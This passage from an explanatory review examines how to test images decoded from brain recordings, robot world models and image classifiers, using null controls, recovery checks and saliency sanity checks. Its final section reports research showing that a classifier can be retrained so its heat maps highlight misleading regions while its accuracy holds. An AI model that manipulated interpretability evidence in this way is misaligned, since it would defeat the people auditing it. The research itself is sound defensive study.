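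The information about the photograph came from the selection step, which compares the images with the right answer. Suppose a generator fed with noise draws one of 40 kinds of scene at random. Five attempts will include the right kind with probability 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12 per cent. A researcher with 100 test photographs would have about 12 apparent successes, enough to fill a figure. Shirakawa and colleagues give examples but no success rate, so their experiment shows that selection can produce convincing pictures from noise, but not how often it does.

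Takagi and Nishimoto used this selection only for the pictures they displayed, and their numerical evaluation averaged over all five images. Shirakawa and colleagues also note that a follow-up report used a fairer rule, showing three images chosen at random from five.

Many of the same critics made a similar complaint about a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, which reconstructed pictures that people had imagined. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) point out that the study's main figures show results from only one participant, which looked noticeably better than the others'. When they ran the published code several times on the same brain data, the images varied and did not consistently match the quality of the published ones. They suspect that the original researchers chose the best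 of several runs, but their evidence does not establish this. The reanalysis is a preprint from the laboratory that developed iCNN, the method the 2024 study claimed to improve on.

### How much a realistic picture proves

Before modern image generators, a sharp and natural image was reasonable evidence of a successful reconstruction, because it was hard to make one by accident. Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence has weakened. Let T mean that a reconstruction truthfully reflects what the person saw, and R that it looks realistic. Then

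P(T | R) = P(R | T)·P(T) / [P(R | T)·P(T) + P(R | not T)·P(not T)].

Suppose that true and false reconstructions are equally common, and that true ones always look realistic. The formula becomes

P(T | R) = 1 / (1 + f),

where f is the share of false reconstructions that look realistic. If f is 5 per cent, a realistic picture has a 0.95 probability of being true. If f is 95 per cent, the probability is only 0.51. We would have said 0.50 before looking, so the picture has told us almost nothing.

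Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the same point as a ratio. If C means that a result looks convincing, then

odds of T after seeing C = odds of T before × P(C | T) / P(C | not T).

In an illustrative example, 95 per cent of true reconstructions and 90 per cent of false ones look realistic, so a true reconstruction is 1.06 times as likely to look realistic as a false one. If the ratio were 1, the picture would have no value as evidence. Making the picture sharper doesn't help, because processing a brain recording cannot add information about the photograph that the recording lacks.

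Additional pictures provide less evidence than independent results would, because they all come from the same generator and share its tendencies. Kamitani and Shirakawa estimate that n results with a correlation of r between them are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 pictures are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and 1,000 to about ten.

### Picking out the right photograph

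Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend judging reconstructions by an *identification test* instead of by how realistic they look. A researcher mixes the photograph that the person saw with 99 others and checks whether the reconstruction resembles it more closely than any of the others. In their example, a true reconstruction succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, while one that contains no information about the photograph succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A success is therefore about 90 times as likely if the reconstruction is true, so with even prior odds, it raises the probability that the reconstruction is true to 90/91, or about 0.99.

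These figures are illustrative, and the 1 per cent depends on the choice of the other photographs. Suppose the 100 candidates consist of ten photographs from each of ten categories. A method that recovers only the category will pick the right photograph 10 per cent of the time. If false reconstructions work this way, the ratio falls to 9 and the probability to 0.90. Choosing all 100 candidates from one category would reduce such a method's success rate to 1 per cent again.

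Most studies use an easier version with only two candidates, the right photograph and one other. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated the expected score when a test has k equally common categories and the method can't distinguish photographs within a category:

accuracy = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)·q,

where q is its accuracy when the two photographs come from different categories. If q is 1, the method scores 75 per cent with two categories and 95 per cent with ten, although it knows nothing about the particular photograph. This also explains a puzzling result from the experiment in which the researchers left out whole clusters. The translators often scored above chance on pairs even when they never identified the right cluster. For example, features wrongly predicted for a skiing photograph may still be closer to skiing than to a giraffe.

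The choice of similarity measure can also inflate the score. In the study of imagined pictures by Koide-Majima and colleagues, accuracy on pairs of natural images was 75.6 per cent for the new method and 50.4 per cent for a rerun of iCNN. But according to Zhang and colleagues, each method was scored with a different similarity measure, its own. Shirakawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem by reconstructing images from predicted CLIP features alone. The images looked very different from their targets, yet accuracy was about 75 per cent when the researchers compared CLIP features and close to chance when they compared pixels. The method had adjusted the images to match the predicted CLIP features, so the CLIP score partly measured how well that adjustment had worked.

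### Null controls

An identification test needs a measured failure rate as well as an assumed one. Shuffling the voxels is one way to get it, but it also destroys the normal relationships between voxels, so the translator receives patterns that no brain would produce. Zhang and colleagues propose using real activity from another trial, with the same generator settings and the same random seeds. They define the *neural dependence* of a method as

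Λ = score with the right brain activity − score with activity from another trial,

and divide it by the amount by which the original score exceeds chance.

They recommend two versions of this null control. In the *between-trial* version, the replacement activity comes from a trial with any other picture. In the *within-category* version, it comes from a trial with a different picture of the same kind. Suppose a method scores 80 per cent on a test where chance is 50 per cent. With activity from another category it scores 50 per cent, and with activity from another picture in the same category it scores 74 per cent. The within-category dependence is then 6 of the 30 points above chance, so only 20 per cent of the method's apparent success depends on the particular picture. The rest comes from recognizing the category.

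Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated this measure on independent data. They also warn that a positive result doesn't guarantee that every visible detail is accurate. For example, a method could read a giraffe's position from brain activity but invent the trees behind it.

A null control should repeat the whole procedure, including any selection. If researchers show the best of five images from real brain data, they should also take the best of five from the replacement data. Kamitani and Shirakawa make this point in reply to the objection that competent researchers already measure chance performance by shuffling their data. A control that tests only the generator would miss the advantage from selection or from test data that leaked into training.

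### Recovery checks

A null control tests whether a picture depends on the brain signal, but not whether the generator could produce the right picture if the translator worked perfectly. Researchers test that with a *recovery check*, in which they compute a photograph's true features, feed them directly to the generator and see whether it reproduces the photograph. The check uses no brain data, so any difference between the output and the photograph must come from the features or the generator.

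When Shirakawa and colleagues ran this check, both text-guided methods produced pictures that showed the right kind of thing but didn't look like the original photograph, while iCNN's pictures closely resembled it. They then tested Brain-Diffuser's components separately. The image features used for its rough first image produced a good likeness of the photograph, while the CLIP features produced pictures that differed greatly from it. The final stage therefore seems to make the picture look more realistic but lose details that the first stage could have preserved.

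A method must pass the recovery check to produce accurate reconstructions, however good the brain data are. It may still fail to read anything from the brain, so the check can't replace a null control. Both tests are still rare. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in ten studies of mental imagery. Five studies partially reported a null control, and one reported it fully, but that study classified brain activity and produced no images. The recovery check applied to four of the ten studies, and none reported it. Some of these studies predate the concerns behind the tests.

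### How the criticised methods did in other tests

The strongest evidence for Brain-Diffuser comes from a benchmark called NSD-Imagery, in which people chose between two reconstructions made by the same method, one from the right brain activity and one from different brain activity. Both benefited equally from the generator prior, so the comparison is a form of between-trial null control. The table shows how often people chose the right reconstruction, using results that Zhang and colleagues compiled from two reports. Chance is 50 per cent.

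| Method | Seen simple shapes | Seen complex scenes | All seen pictures | All imagined content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 81 | 88 | 84 | 78 |
| MindEye2 | 76 | 91 | 83 | 57 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 72 | 88 | 80 | 74 |
| iCNN | 76 | 73 | 75 | 66 |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49 | 50 | 50 | 53 |

Brain-Diffuser clearly drew on the brain signal. It did much better than iCNN on complex scenes, though slightly worse on shapes. This partly fits the critics' account, because five of the six complex scenes came from NSD, and recognizing the kind of scene would often be enough to tell them apart. But that can't easily explain Brain-Diffuser's score of 72 per cent on simple shapes. Its image features, which did well in the recovery check, may have supplied some information about form.

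Takagi and Nishimoto's method did no better than chance, even on scenes, although Shirakawa and colleagues found that it usually captured the subject of ordinary NSD photographs.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a reconstruction. Takagi and Nishimoto aimed to produce realistic images with "high semantic fidelity", meaning that they show the same kind of thing the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues accept that such images can be useful, but would call them visualizations of decoded meaning rather than reconstructions. If a person saw a particular giraffe and the method produced a generic one in a different pose, the image would meet Takagi and Nishimoto's standard but not Shirakawa and colleagues'.

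### Pictures that nobody else can see

With imagined pictures, there is no photograph to compare the reconstruction with. Researchers usually ask people to memorize a picture, recall it later in the scanner, and then compare the reconstruction with the original. But a person may remember the picture wrongly or imagine only part of it. If s is what the person actually imagined, p is the memorized picture and x is the reconstruction, then for any distance measure d,

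|d(x, p) − d(x, s)| ≤ d(p, s).

The error in the measured distance can therefore be as large as the difference between the memorized picture and the imagined one, which nobody can measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that averaging over many trials won't remove this error, because it varies systematically with people's ability to imagine. For similarity scores and human ratings, there is no general bound of this kind.

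Results for seen pictures are also a poor guide to results for imagined ones. MindEye2 had the highest score for seen scenes, but its overall score fell from 83 to 57 per cent when people imagined the content. On imagined simple shapes it scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing. MIRAGE's overall score fell by only 6 points. The overall scores for seen and imagined content are not exactly comparable, because the imagined content included single-word concepts that had no counterpart among the seen pictures.

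These scores also come from cooperative people who imagined content that researchers had specified, and each reconstruction used an average over several trials. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such images are unsuitable as evidence of what someone remembers or intends. They also warn about using the images to assess unresponsive patients. A doctor could take a clear image as a sign of awareness when the generator had supplied most of the image, or take a failed reconstruction as a sign that the patient was unaware.

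## Robot world models decoded into images

A robot with a world model can try out actions inside the model before carrying them out. Many recent world models predict only internal states, so a trial run produces lists of numbers. Researchers often train a decoder to turn these lists into pictures, and describe the result as what the robot "imagined". As with images reconstructed from brain activity, part of the picture may come from what the decoder learned about typical images rather than from the model's prediction. A robot's predictions are easier to check, though, because researchers can have the robot carry out the planned actions and compare the prediction with what happens.

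### Planning without pictures

Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, built a controller for an existing world model called LeWorldModel (LeWM). LeWM is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which means that it learns to predict the internal state that the next camera image will produce, not the image itself. In one of the test tasks, PushT, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The controller makes each decision as follows:

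1. An encoder turns the last three camera images and a picture of the goal into lists of 192 numbers.
2. The controller proposes 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
3. LeWM predicts the internal state after the first block, then uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and so on.
4. The controller calculates the distance between each predicted state and the goal, dⱼ = |ẑⱼ − z_G|²/192, where ẑⱼ is the predicted state after block j and z_G is the goal's state.
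5. It uses the predictions and distances to revise the plan, and repeats this three times.
6. The agent carries out the first block, and the controller starts again with new camera images.

None of these steps produces a picture of the future. Bansal and colleagues trained their decoder afterwards, and training it didn't affect the controller. The decoder's images are side outputs, like the object boxes in some driving systems, and no action depends on them.

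A few planners use decoded images. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its comparison, based on Dreamer, an older type of world model. This planner has to decode the predicted result of each candidate plan into a picture, because it ranks plans higher when their pictures have a smaller pixel error from the goal picture.

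### Checking the decoder first

Researchers often measure a decoder's accuracy by its *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(M²/E),

where E is the average squared difference between the pixels of the decoded image and the real one, and M is the full range of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.001 gives 30 dB.

Bansal and colleagues trained one decoder for PushT and another for TwoRooms, a task in which an agent goes through a doorway to reach a target. The TwoRooms decoder reached a PSNR of 54.8 dB on episodes it had not seen in training, so its images are almost exact copies. But PSNR means little without a baseline, because most of a TwoRooms image never changes. A decoder that always drew the average image would score about 27 dB. The trained decoder's squared error is 324 times smaller than that baseline's.

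The PushT decoder's error is only 3.7 times smaller than the error from using the average image as the prediction. Blur in its pictures is therefore weak evidence that the world model is uncertain, and Bansal and colleagues advise looking only at the rough position of objects. Another test of the decoder gave a ratio of 7.1, but it split the data by frame, so the training set probably included near-copies of the test images.

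To separate the decoder's errors from the world model's, Bansal and colleagues show three rows of pictures:

- *Actual:* the real camera images.
- *Re-encoded:* the result of passing those images through the encoder and then the decoder.
- *Imagined:* the decoded predictions.

The re-encoded row works like the recovery check for brain decoders. If it differs from the actual row, the world model's predictions didn't cause that difference. Bansal and colleagues attribute any such difference to the decoder, but the encoder may also have discarded the missing detail. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the decoder works on predictions. A predicted state can be unlike any state that a real image produces, and the decoder may then produce a misleading image.

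Even when a decoder is accurate, people can interpret its images differently. In the TwoRooms example, the prediction is good for the first block of actions and then goes wrong. The paper's text describes the model as crossing a wall when it should not, but the caption describes the imagined agent as stuck against the wall while the real one goes through the doorway. A program that located the agent in each decoded frame could settle the question. The real agent still succeeded, stopping 15.5 pixels from the target when the limit was 16.

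### Clear images and failed control

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) found that a world model's predictions can decode into clear images while its controller fails. They gave LeWM a second planner, which chooses intermediate goals for the original planner to reach. Although this should help with distant goals, at first it lowered success in PushT from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent when the goal was 50 steps away.

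Caselli and colleagues trained a decoder to find out whether the predicted states had lost the information needed for control. The decoded predictions had a PSNR of 33.08 dB, compared with 36.89 dB for states encoded from real images. The researchers concluded that a complete loss of visual information was unlikely to be the cause.

Caselli and colleagues' squared errors are not directly comparable with Bansal and colleagues'. They report an error of 0.0097 for the predictions, which would give only about 20 dB if pixels ranged from 0 to 1. Getting 33.08 dB from that error requires a pixel range of about 4.4. A common way of standardizing colours before an image enters a network produces roughly that range, so the researchers probably measured the error on standardized images. Dividing the error by 4.4² converts it to about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

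The table puts both papers on that scale. Bansal and colleagues don't report a PSNR for the average images or the PushT decoder, so those values come from the formula.

| Image | Reported squared error | Error on a 0–1 scale | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, average image | 0.00193 | 0.00193 | 27.1 |
| TwoRooms, Bansal and colleagues' decoder | 0.000006 | 0.000006 | 54.8 |
| PushT, average image | 0.00473 | 0.00473 | 23.3 |
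| PushT, Bansal and colleagues' decoder | 0.00128 | 0.00128 | 28.9 |
| PushT, Caselli and colleagues' decoder, real images | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | 36.9 |
| PushT, Caselli and colleagues' decoder, predictions | 0.0097 | 0.0005 | 33.1 |

Judging by the reported errors, Caselli and colleagues' decoder looks about three times worse than Bansal and colleagues' at drawing real PushT images, but after conversion its error is about six times smaller. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different test images.

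The 33.08 dB figure is also weaker evidence about the controller than it seems. Caselli and colleagues measured it on predictions for actions from recorded demonstrations, not for actions the new planner had chosen. They had trained the decoder to draw the real future image from such predictions. A decoder trained this way can learn to correct the world model's typical mistakes, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

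When the researchers decoded the goals the planner had chosen, the pictures were diffuse and did not show clearly where the objects were. Further tests showed that these goals were the main problem. When the researchers replaced them with states from a recorded demonstration, the original planner succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time.

The planner had exploited a weakness in the world model. It searches for plans whose predicted final state is close to the goal, and it can try actions unlike any in the training data. In a two-stage test, the predicted final state of its chosen plan had an error of 0.011, compared with 0.216 for the prediction from the recorded actions. But the predicted intermediate state had an error of 0.347, compared with 0.081. The plan seemed to end in the right place, but its first stage was a poor target for the robot. Hegde and colleagues found a similar problem when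 planners searched freely over actions. Those planners succeeded only 3 to 8 per cent of the time with every world model tested.

Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to plans similar to those in the training data. The decoded goals became sharper, and success rose to 48.7 per cent. It reached 64.0 per cent when the controller also kept to one sequence of intermediate goals instead of choosing new ones. These figures are the best from several planner settings, so they may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

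The decoder drew sharp pictures from ordinary states, so blur was a useful warning that the planner might have chosen an unusual state. Blur from Bansal and colleagues' PushT decoder would have been much weaker evidence of this.

### Objects that the decoder adds

Hegde and colleagues' model, LeWAM, predicts both actions and future internal states. To test whether it ignored irrelevant objects, the researchers added two moving gray boxes to scenes in which a robot arm had to lift something. They then trained a decoder to turn the finished model's internal states into pictures. In the pictures of predicted states, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. The researchers believe the misplaced boxes were "an artifact of the decoder hallucinating".

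Their probes support this explanation. A linear probe on LeWAM's internal state explained none of the variation in the boxes' positions. The same kind of probe explained 86 per cent on a comparison model that learned to reconstruct images. Every training scene contained two boxes, so a decoder could learn to draw them without information about their positions. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and its predictions for LeWAM still correlated weakly (0.16) with the boxes' true positions. Giving the decoder internal states from a different scene, a null control like those for brain decoders, would show whether the drawn boxes depended on the scene at all.

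An impossible scene can also come from the world model. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) calls this *latent hallucination*. In one of its examples, a model predicts an agent's movement through a maze, and by step 17 the decoded image looks normal but shows the agent in a part of the maze that the real agent never visits.

Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce, such as an agent inside a wall, from states that are possible but don't follow from the action taken. A viewer may be able to see in an image that an agent is inside a wall, but has to know which action was taken to recognize the second kind of error.

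Their method looks for errors without decoding anything. They train a separate network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted state is from the states that could follow the current one. Given a hallucinated prediction and an accurate one, the network gives the hallucinated one the higher error score up to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This version ignores the action, so it is better suited to finding impossible states than wrong responses to an action. The researchers also tried taking the action into account, but this added little in their two simple navigation tasks.

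### Comparing predictions with real outcomes

A more direct test is to carry out the actions and compare the world model's prediction with the real result. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, turn this into a definition. Let f be the real dynamics, so that action a takes the world from state s to f(s, a). Let r(s) be the internal state that the model computes from its observations of s, and let f̂ be the model's predictor. The model must satisfy

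f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)), for every state s and action a.

Encoding the world and then predicting the effect of an action should give the same result as carrying out the action and then encoding the new state. Kindlmann and Scheidegger's condition for charts has the same form. The model must also assign different internal states to different states of the world. Otherwise, an encoder could assign every image the same list of numbers, which would be easy to predict.

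Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model that meets both conditions *faithful*. In their sense, a faithful model is one that matches its environment.

To measure how closely a model meets the first condition, they use *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). The model receives the start of a recorded run and the next H actions, and predicts one step after another without seeing any new images. Let ẑ be its final prediction, z the internal state encoded from what really happened, and z̄ the average of z over all the test runs. Then

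LRC(H) = 1 − Σ|z − ẑ|² / Σ|z − z̄|²,

where the sums cover all the runs. A score of 1 (100 per cent) means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than always predicting the average. LRC compares internal states with each other, so the researchers use separate probes to check whether those states contain the real positions and velocities.

LeWM and two other world models, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, were tested on three simple simulated tasks. In one of them, CartPole, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The table gives CartPole results for models that received either the simulator's true state or one camera image and the true velocities.

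| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps (%) | LRC after 30 steps (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Image and velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| LeWM | Image and velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

Given an image and velocities, TD-MPC2 made 30-step predictions that were hardly better than the average, but it earned almost as much reward as with the true state. LeWM predicted its own internal states very well from the same input but earned little reward. Accurate 30-step predictions were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high reward.

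TD-MPC2 learns its controller together with its world model, so the controller may contain knowledge of the task that the predictor lacks. LeWM has no controller of its own and must plan using its predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that 30 steps are too few to plan the whole swing.

In their abstract, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider go further and claim that none of the models "solves the task by actually faithfully modeling the dynamics". LeWM with the true state looks like an exception, since it scored 99.9 per cent after 30 steps and earned a reward of 757. The claim better fits the models that used camera images. They describe their results as counterexamples from simple environments, not as evidence that every latent world model fails in this way.

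The probes generally recovered position more accurately than velocity, a difference that would be easy to miss in decoded images. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7 per cent of those of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, while velocity errors were between 3 and 22 per cent. A single image shows the angle of the pole but not how fast it is moving, so a decoder could draw the current scene perfectly from a state with the wrong velocity, and the next prediction would still be wrong.

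In another experiment, the researchers planned with the real CartPole simulator. When they added noise to the simulated movement, LRC and reward both fell, even though a probe could still read every state perfectly. When they added noise only to the encoder, LRC fell sharply but reward sometimes stayed high. A low LRC score is therefore a reason to distrust a model's predictions, but it does not mean the controller will fail.

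### Changing a pendulum's predicted motion

A model that predicts recorded runs well may still respond incorrectly to a change. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested this with TD-MPC2 and a simulated pendulum. They trained 35 models, five for each of seven training set-ups, and fitted a linear formula to convert internal states into the kind of observations the models had received.

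The researchers first compared the models' predictions with those of a *memorizer*, a program that finds the most similar recorded observation and copies what happened next. This is a more demanding null control than a network with random weights, because copying can work well over short periods. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is the score for predicting no movement. After ten steps, the standard model scored 0.58 and its memorizer 0.28. The models beat the memorizer by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven set-ups. After 25 steps, the standard model scored −0.01, no better than predicting that the pendulum would stay still.

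The researchers then changed part of a model's internal state and let it predict what would follow. They compared the effect with the effect of the corresponding change in the simulator:

relative error = |Δŷ − Δy| / |Δy|,

where Δŷ is the change in the model's prediction and Δy is the change in the simulator. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that didn't respond at all would have an error of 1.

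The average errors for the seven set-ups ranged from 0.84 to 1.05 after five steps, from 1.29 to 1.61 after ten, and from 1.73 to 2.27 after 25. After ten steps or more, every set-up did worse on average than a model that did not respond to the changes at all, even though the models had beaten the memorizer at ten steps. By contrast, similar edits to the taxi model's internal position usually changed its next turn as its map predicted.

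A response in the right direction can still have an error above 1. For example, if the response is 2.5 times the correct size, the error is 1.5. The test also used unusually fast pendulum movements, outside the models' training data. Francisco and colleagues add that their linear formula may have missed dynamics that the model represents nonlinearly, or outside the part of the internal state that they changed. The results are therefore evidence against TD-MPC2 having a simple, general model of the pendulum, but not against every way it could represent the motion.

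### Robots that generate video with their actions

Hegde and colleagues describe several *world action models*, robot systems that generate a video of the future as well as the actions to carry out. Dreamitate generates a video of a tool being moved, tracks the tool through the frames and converts its path into robot movements, so it needs the video to choose its actions. Unified World Models generates video and actions by separate but linked processes, so it can also choose actions without generating a video. Cosmos Policy generates actions, future states and estimates of their value together. As with a driving model's stated reasons, agreement between the video and the actions wouldn't show that one caused the other.

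A generated video can also look coherent but leave out the step that completes the task. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard and close the latch. The video shows the arm placing the cup and pushing the door shut, but ends with the latch open. Every movement is physically possible, and each frame follows from the one before. LRC wouldn't detect the omission, because it tests whether predictions match the effects of the actions, not whether the actions achieve the goal. Pixel error might not either, because the latch fills little of the picture.

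A decoded image of a plan's last frame can also miss a flaw in the plan, as an early version of LePlanner shows. Its training rewarded plans for reaching the goal by the end of the fifth block of actions, even when the goal was only one block away. In one comparison, a plan that delayed and a plan that arrived at once had the same final distance from the goal, 0.014, so their decoded last frames would probably have looked alike. But when the agent carried out only the first block before replanning, each new plan again put off arrival until the fifth block. The agent succeeded in 52 per cent of PushT episodes this way, compared with 88 per cent when it carried out each plan in full.

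Bansal and colleagues found the cause by plotting the predicted distance after every block, not by looking at decoded images. They then trained the controller to reach each goal at the point where the recorded run had reached it. Success with frequent replanning rose to 94 per cent.

Checking whether an imagined video completes its task requires testing the final state as well as the steps. PushT already tests the final state of real episodes by requiring the block to be within 20 pixels and 20 degrees of its target. A program could apply the same rule to the last imagined frame, then compare the result with what happens when the robot carries out the actions. In a task that involves closing a latch, if the robot often closes it after a video that leaves it open, the video doesn't reliably predict the robot's behaviour. If the robot leaves it open too, researchers could swap in an ending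 with the latch closed, as in the test suggested for maze drawings, to see whether the video influences the robot's actions.

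## Heat maps and synthetic images of what a network responds to

Developers have to train decoders to produce pictures of a robot's predicted future, but researchers can calculate other pictures directly from a network's weights. A *heat map* colours the parts of a photograph that mattered most to the network's answer. A *feature image* is a synthetic picture that strongly activates one chosen *unit*, either a single neuron or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. These pictures can mislead too. Some heat maps barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, and a developer can make a unit's feature image show the Mona Lisa.

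### Making a heat map

An image classifier gives each possible label a score. The simplest heat map shows how sensitive one of these scores is to each pixel. If S(x) is the score for "bird" on the photograph x, the map's value at pixel i is

Eᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ.

The gradient is how fast the network's score changes as a pixel gets brighter. If it is 0.02, brightening the pixel by a small amount δ raises the score by about 0.02δ. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

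The gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the score for "bird" rises as more of the beak becomes visible but levels off once half of it is in view. In a photograph of the whole beak, the gradient there is close to zero, although covering the beak would lower the score a lot. Gradient maps are also noisy. Researchers have proposed many alternatives:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
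- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the maps for several copies of the photograph with added noise.
- *Guided backpropagation* sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures.
- *Grad-CAM* uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each position still corresponds to a region of the photograph. It weights each unit's activations by the unit's average effect on the score and adds them up, which gives a coarse map.
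- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the score among the units of the layer before, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

### Making a feature image

A feature image comes from the same kind of gradient, but the computer uses it to change the picture. If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)],

where R(x) is a penalty called a *regularizer* and λ sets its strength. The computer usually starts with random noise. It calculates how each pixel affects the quantity in brackets, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this many times.

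Without a regularizer, the result is often a mess of repeated patterns that people can't recognize. A common choice of R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth pictures. Other methods blur the image as they go, or require it to activate the unit even after small shifts and rotations. All of these affect what the picture shows. If a unit responds to fine texture, for example, a strong smoothness penalty may remove the texture that activates it. Some researchers use an image generator to keep the picture realistic, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that it is then unclear how much of the picture comes from the generator.

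### Replacing trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a null control for heat maps, also called saliency maps. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random ones and made the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change.

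The researchers randomized the weights in stages, from the last layer back to the first. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. After each stage, they compared the new map with the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

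When researchers randomized the network's layers, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so these methods passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps after several stages. But these maps have positive and negative values, and when the researchers took the signs into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

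The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a row of five pixels from a white digit on a black background has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. If the gradients are random, say 0.6, −0.3, −0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, then gradient × input gives 0, 0, −0.7, 0.4, 0. The map is blank wherever the image is black, so the digit's shape appears whatever the network has learned. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication makes the input's structure appear in the map. They add that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

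In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. The network could only guess on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. The methods that failed produced pictures strikingly like those from an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A viewer could easily mistake an edge detector's outline of a bird for the reason a network answered "bird".

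### Disputes about the randomization test

Correct maps may look the same for a trained network and one with random weights. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the digit is the only object, so both networks may respond mostly to it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the maps should differ in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. It passed this test, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the task may have caused its earlier failure.

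If a method's map of an ordinary photograph of a bird looks the same after all the network's weights are randomized, the map can't show what the network learned about birds, even if the method works well on a different task.

A method can also pass for a bad reason, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed. A popular measure of the similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

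(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB measures how far they vary together, and C is a small constant. If a method draws fresh random noise each time, σ_AB is about zero and so is the factor. The method would get one of the best possible scores without using the network. Gradient maps are noisy, so this may explain part of their success.

Binder and colleagues add that even a perfectly faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the later layers receive no information about it, so the map should leave it blank whatever the later layers' weights are. In a different test, the researchers blurred the most highlighted regions of a photograph and measured how much the score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better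 here than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But the argument about early layers doesn't apply once those layers are also randomized, and guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even then. The test is still useful for ruling out a method on a particular task.

Passing the randomization test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradient × input and LRP both pass after a simple change that makes the labels compete for each pixel. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on heat maps from a new image classifier. The maps changed a lot when the weights were randomized, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Maps of random noise would have changed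 just as much, so this conclusion needs other support.

### Training a network to give a misleading heat map

In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that a developer can alter a network's heat maps and largely keep its accuracy. They took three trained image classifiers and continued training them to minimize

L = L(classification) + λ·L(map),

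where the first term penalizes wrong answers and the second penalizes heat maps that differ from what the developer wants. In one version, the developer wants every map to highlight the edges of the picture, whatever it shows. By the researchers' criterion, this worked for Grad-CAM on between 82 and 97 per cent of 10,000 photographs, depending on the classifier. Accuracy fell by only about 2 per cent. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization test, so passing gives no protection against this kind of manipulation.

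In another version, Heo and colleagues tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck", so that the elephant map would highlight the truck. The swap was clear in one classifier and nearly complete in another, but it failed in the third.

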